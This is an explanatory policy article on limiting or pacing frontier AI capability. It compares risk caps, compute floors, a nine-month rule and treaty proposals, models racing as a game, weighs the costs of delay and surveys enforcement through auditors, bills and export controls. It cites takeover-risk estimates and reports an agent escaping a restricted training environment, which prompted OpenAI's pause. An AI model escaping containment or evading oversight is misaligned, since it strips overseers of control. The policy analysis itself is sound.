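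The risk cap comes closest to limiting what people fear, but the figures are alarming. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in a year and a half. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in this example is 75%. With the cap, the United States might reduce it to around 40% while staying ahead of China. They calculate that, with three companies, a 40% total risk works out to roughly 1% per company per month. By comparison, they note, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

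A monthly cap also allows more total risk the longer the transition lasts. If the risks are independent, three companies each running a 1% monthly risk reach a 40% chance of catastrophe after 17 months and 66% after three years. Keeping the total at 40% over three years would require a monthly cap of about 0.5% per company. Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

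They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also favours a conditional rule and proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

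Amodei wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He rejects halting AI development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### One model under each rule

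A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Several companies have agreed on a minimum pretraining loss of 0.72, and one of them trains a model with a loss of 0.74. After months of reinforcement learning, the model designs and runs AI experiments better than the company's best researchers. It is unremarkable at law, medicine and politics, and the company uses it only internally.

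| Rule | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Loss limit alone | The company may use it freely |
| OpenAI's full proposal | The company may use it if other evaluations raise no alarm, or if it shows that it can monitor the model |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Unclear, because AI research may not count as a broad range of tasks |
| Aguirre's ceiling | Illegal if regulators consider it general |
| MIRI's treaty | Illegal to train if training takes more than 10²⁴ operations |
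| Compute floors | The company may use it for capability research, with 5% of its compute |
| Nine-month rule | The company may sell access at once but must wait nine months to use it for AI research |
| Risk cap | The assessors decide |

A definition of superintelligence based on breadth could exclude this model, even though a system that excels only at AI research might build a successor that excels at everything. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would therefore need to include tests of AI research ability.

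Compute floors would slow the company down, but perhaps not enough. Cutting the 64% in Larsen and Dean's illustration to 5% would be a 13-fold reduction, which a model could cancel out by learning 13 times as much from the same computation. The nine-month rule deals with the danger most directly. The nine months start when training finishes, so the company could not avoid the wait by adding reinforcement learning to an old model.

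### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith shows that competition in AI need not be a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an example with two rival countries, there is a 50% chance of extinction if yours builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if the rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world is halfway between what each side wants.

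Give a world led by your country a value of 1, extinction 0, and a world led by the rival *v*. If the rival races, winning the race is worth 0.5 to you and letting the rival win is worth 0.4*v*, so you should race too. If the rival goes slowly, racing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth

0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2

which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11. You should therefore go slowly if the rival does, unless you think a world led by the rival would be worth less than about a ninth of one led by you. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction really is in a prisoner's dilemma. So is one that greatly underestimates the danger, or its position is worse still, since it may not want an agreement at all. For everyone else, Carlsmith argues, assuming that the other side will cheat can itself start the race.

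How long to slow AI development depends on how much harm the delay does. Carlsmith puts the average person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom, who considers only people alive today, favours a delay of a few years at most. Both arguments count against a ban that ends only when somebody proves superintelligence safe, because each extra year does harm even after most of the useful safety work is finished.

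Restraint can also make things worse, and Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft made by competing companies. No neutral body could easily do this for the United States and China. To judge whether an American system was safe, inspectors would need its most valuable secrets, and the US government would expect some inspectors to pass those secrets to the Chinese government. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects or letting one country dominate, but either would give a few people enormous power.

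Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian countries. A badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or end with a sudden jump in capability that society is not ready for. Even so, Carlsmith thinks governments should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI down.

### The case against binding limits

President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). His administration prefers voluntary commitments and does not want the United States to fall far behind China. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the outputs of American models and use American methods. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up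 if American companies stopped. By these estimates, the United States would have a little time to slow down alone before China caught up.

Some people doubt that superintelligence is near, or that current methods could ever produce it. If they are right, a limit set just below superintelligence would hardly restrict anyone, since no one will reach it. Their doubt is a much better argument against Sanders and Casar's bill, which would stop advanced development immediately and might cover existing systems. Relying on that doubt would also be unwise, because forecasters have often underestimated recent progress.

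Governments can restrict specific abilities, amounts of computation or uses of a model without measuring intelligence, much as they regulate the sale of explosives without a general theory of danger. They can therefore set limits even if, as others object, nobody can cap intelligence because it is not a single quantity. That objection is a fair criticism of any limit expressed as one number, as the invented model shows.

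The strongest objection to a limit is that it could harm people who would have benefited from superintelligence. About 60 million people die every year. If safe superintelligence could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a needless year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. To justify a limit, its supporters have to show that the delay makes catastrophe less likely, and by how much.

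Opponents also suspect the companies' motives, since strict rules can protect established firms from new competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Anthropic could afford an expensive approval process more easily than a start-up could. A rule that applied only to the few companies with the most compute would largely avoid this problem.

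### Who could enforce a limit

AI companies have shown that they can slow down voluntarily for a while. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its investors did not seem to object, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

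An agreement among competitors is harder. Companies cannot inspect one another's most valuable secrets, and their main way to punish a cheat is to speed up too. Such an agreement may also be illegal. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Newton suggests that an antitrust waiver for safety work might be useful enough to outweigh concerns that it would help the leading companies consolidate their power.

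Outside auditors could carry out the inspections. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement implements a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September. The agreement sets no capability limit, but the same auditors could check compliance with one later.

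Congress could give a limit the force of law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would allow this, each with a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government may evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but the act sets no binding safety standards for developers |
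| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal capability limit, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At their recent pace, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

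A national law would not bind other countries. An international agreement could start with chips, since a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, are essential to making the most advanced ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines technical measures that governments could prepare for a coordinated halt. But some chips are smuggled. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026).

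Better training methods make hidden chips more useful every year. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress in these methods would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. He therefore thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, but is much less hopeful about decades.

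On 12 June 2026, without any new law, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement. The government can therefore act within days, but developers have no published capability limit to follow. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tests models.

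Export controls work best on models that a company offers to customers. They can sometimes apply to in-house models too, because American rules may treat sharing controlled technology with foreign staff as an export. But officials could use them to stop the invented AI researcher only if they knew it existed, and they might not find out without evaluators inside the company.
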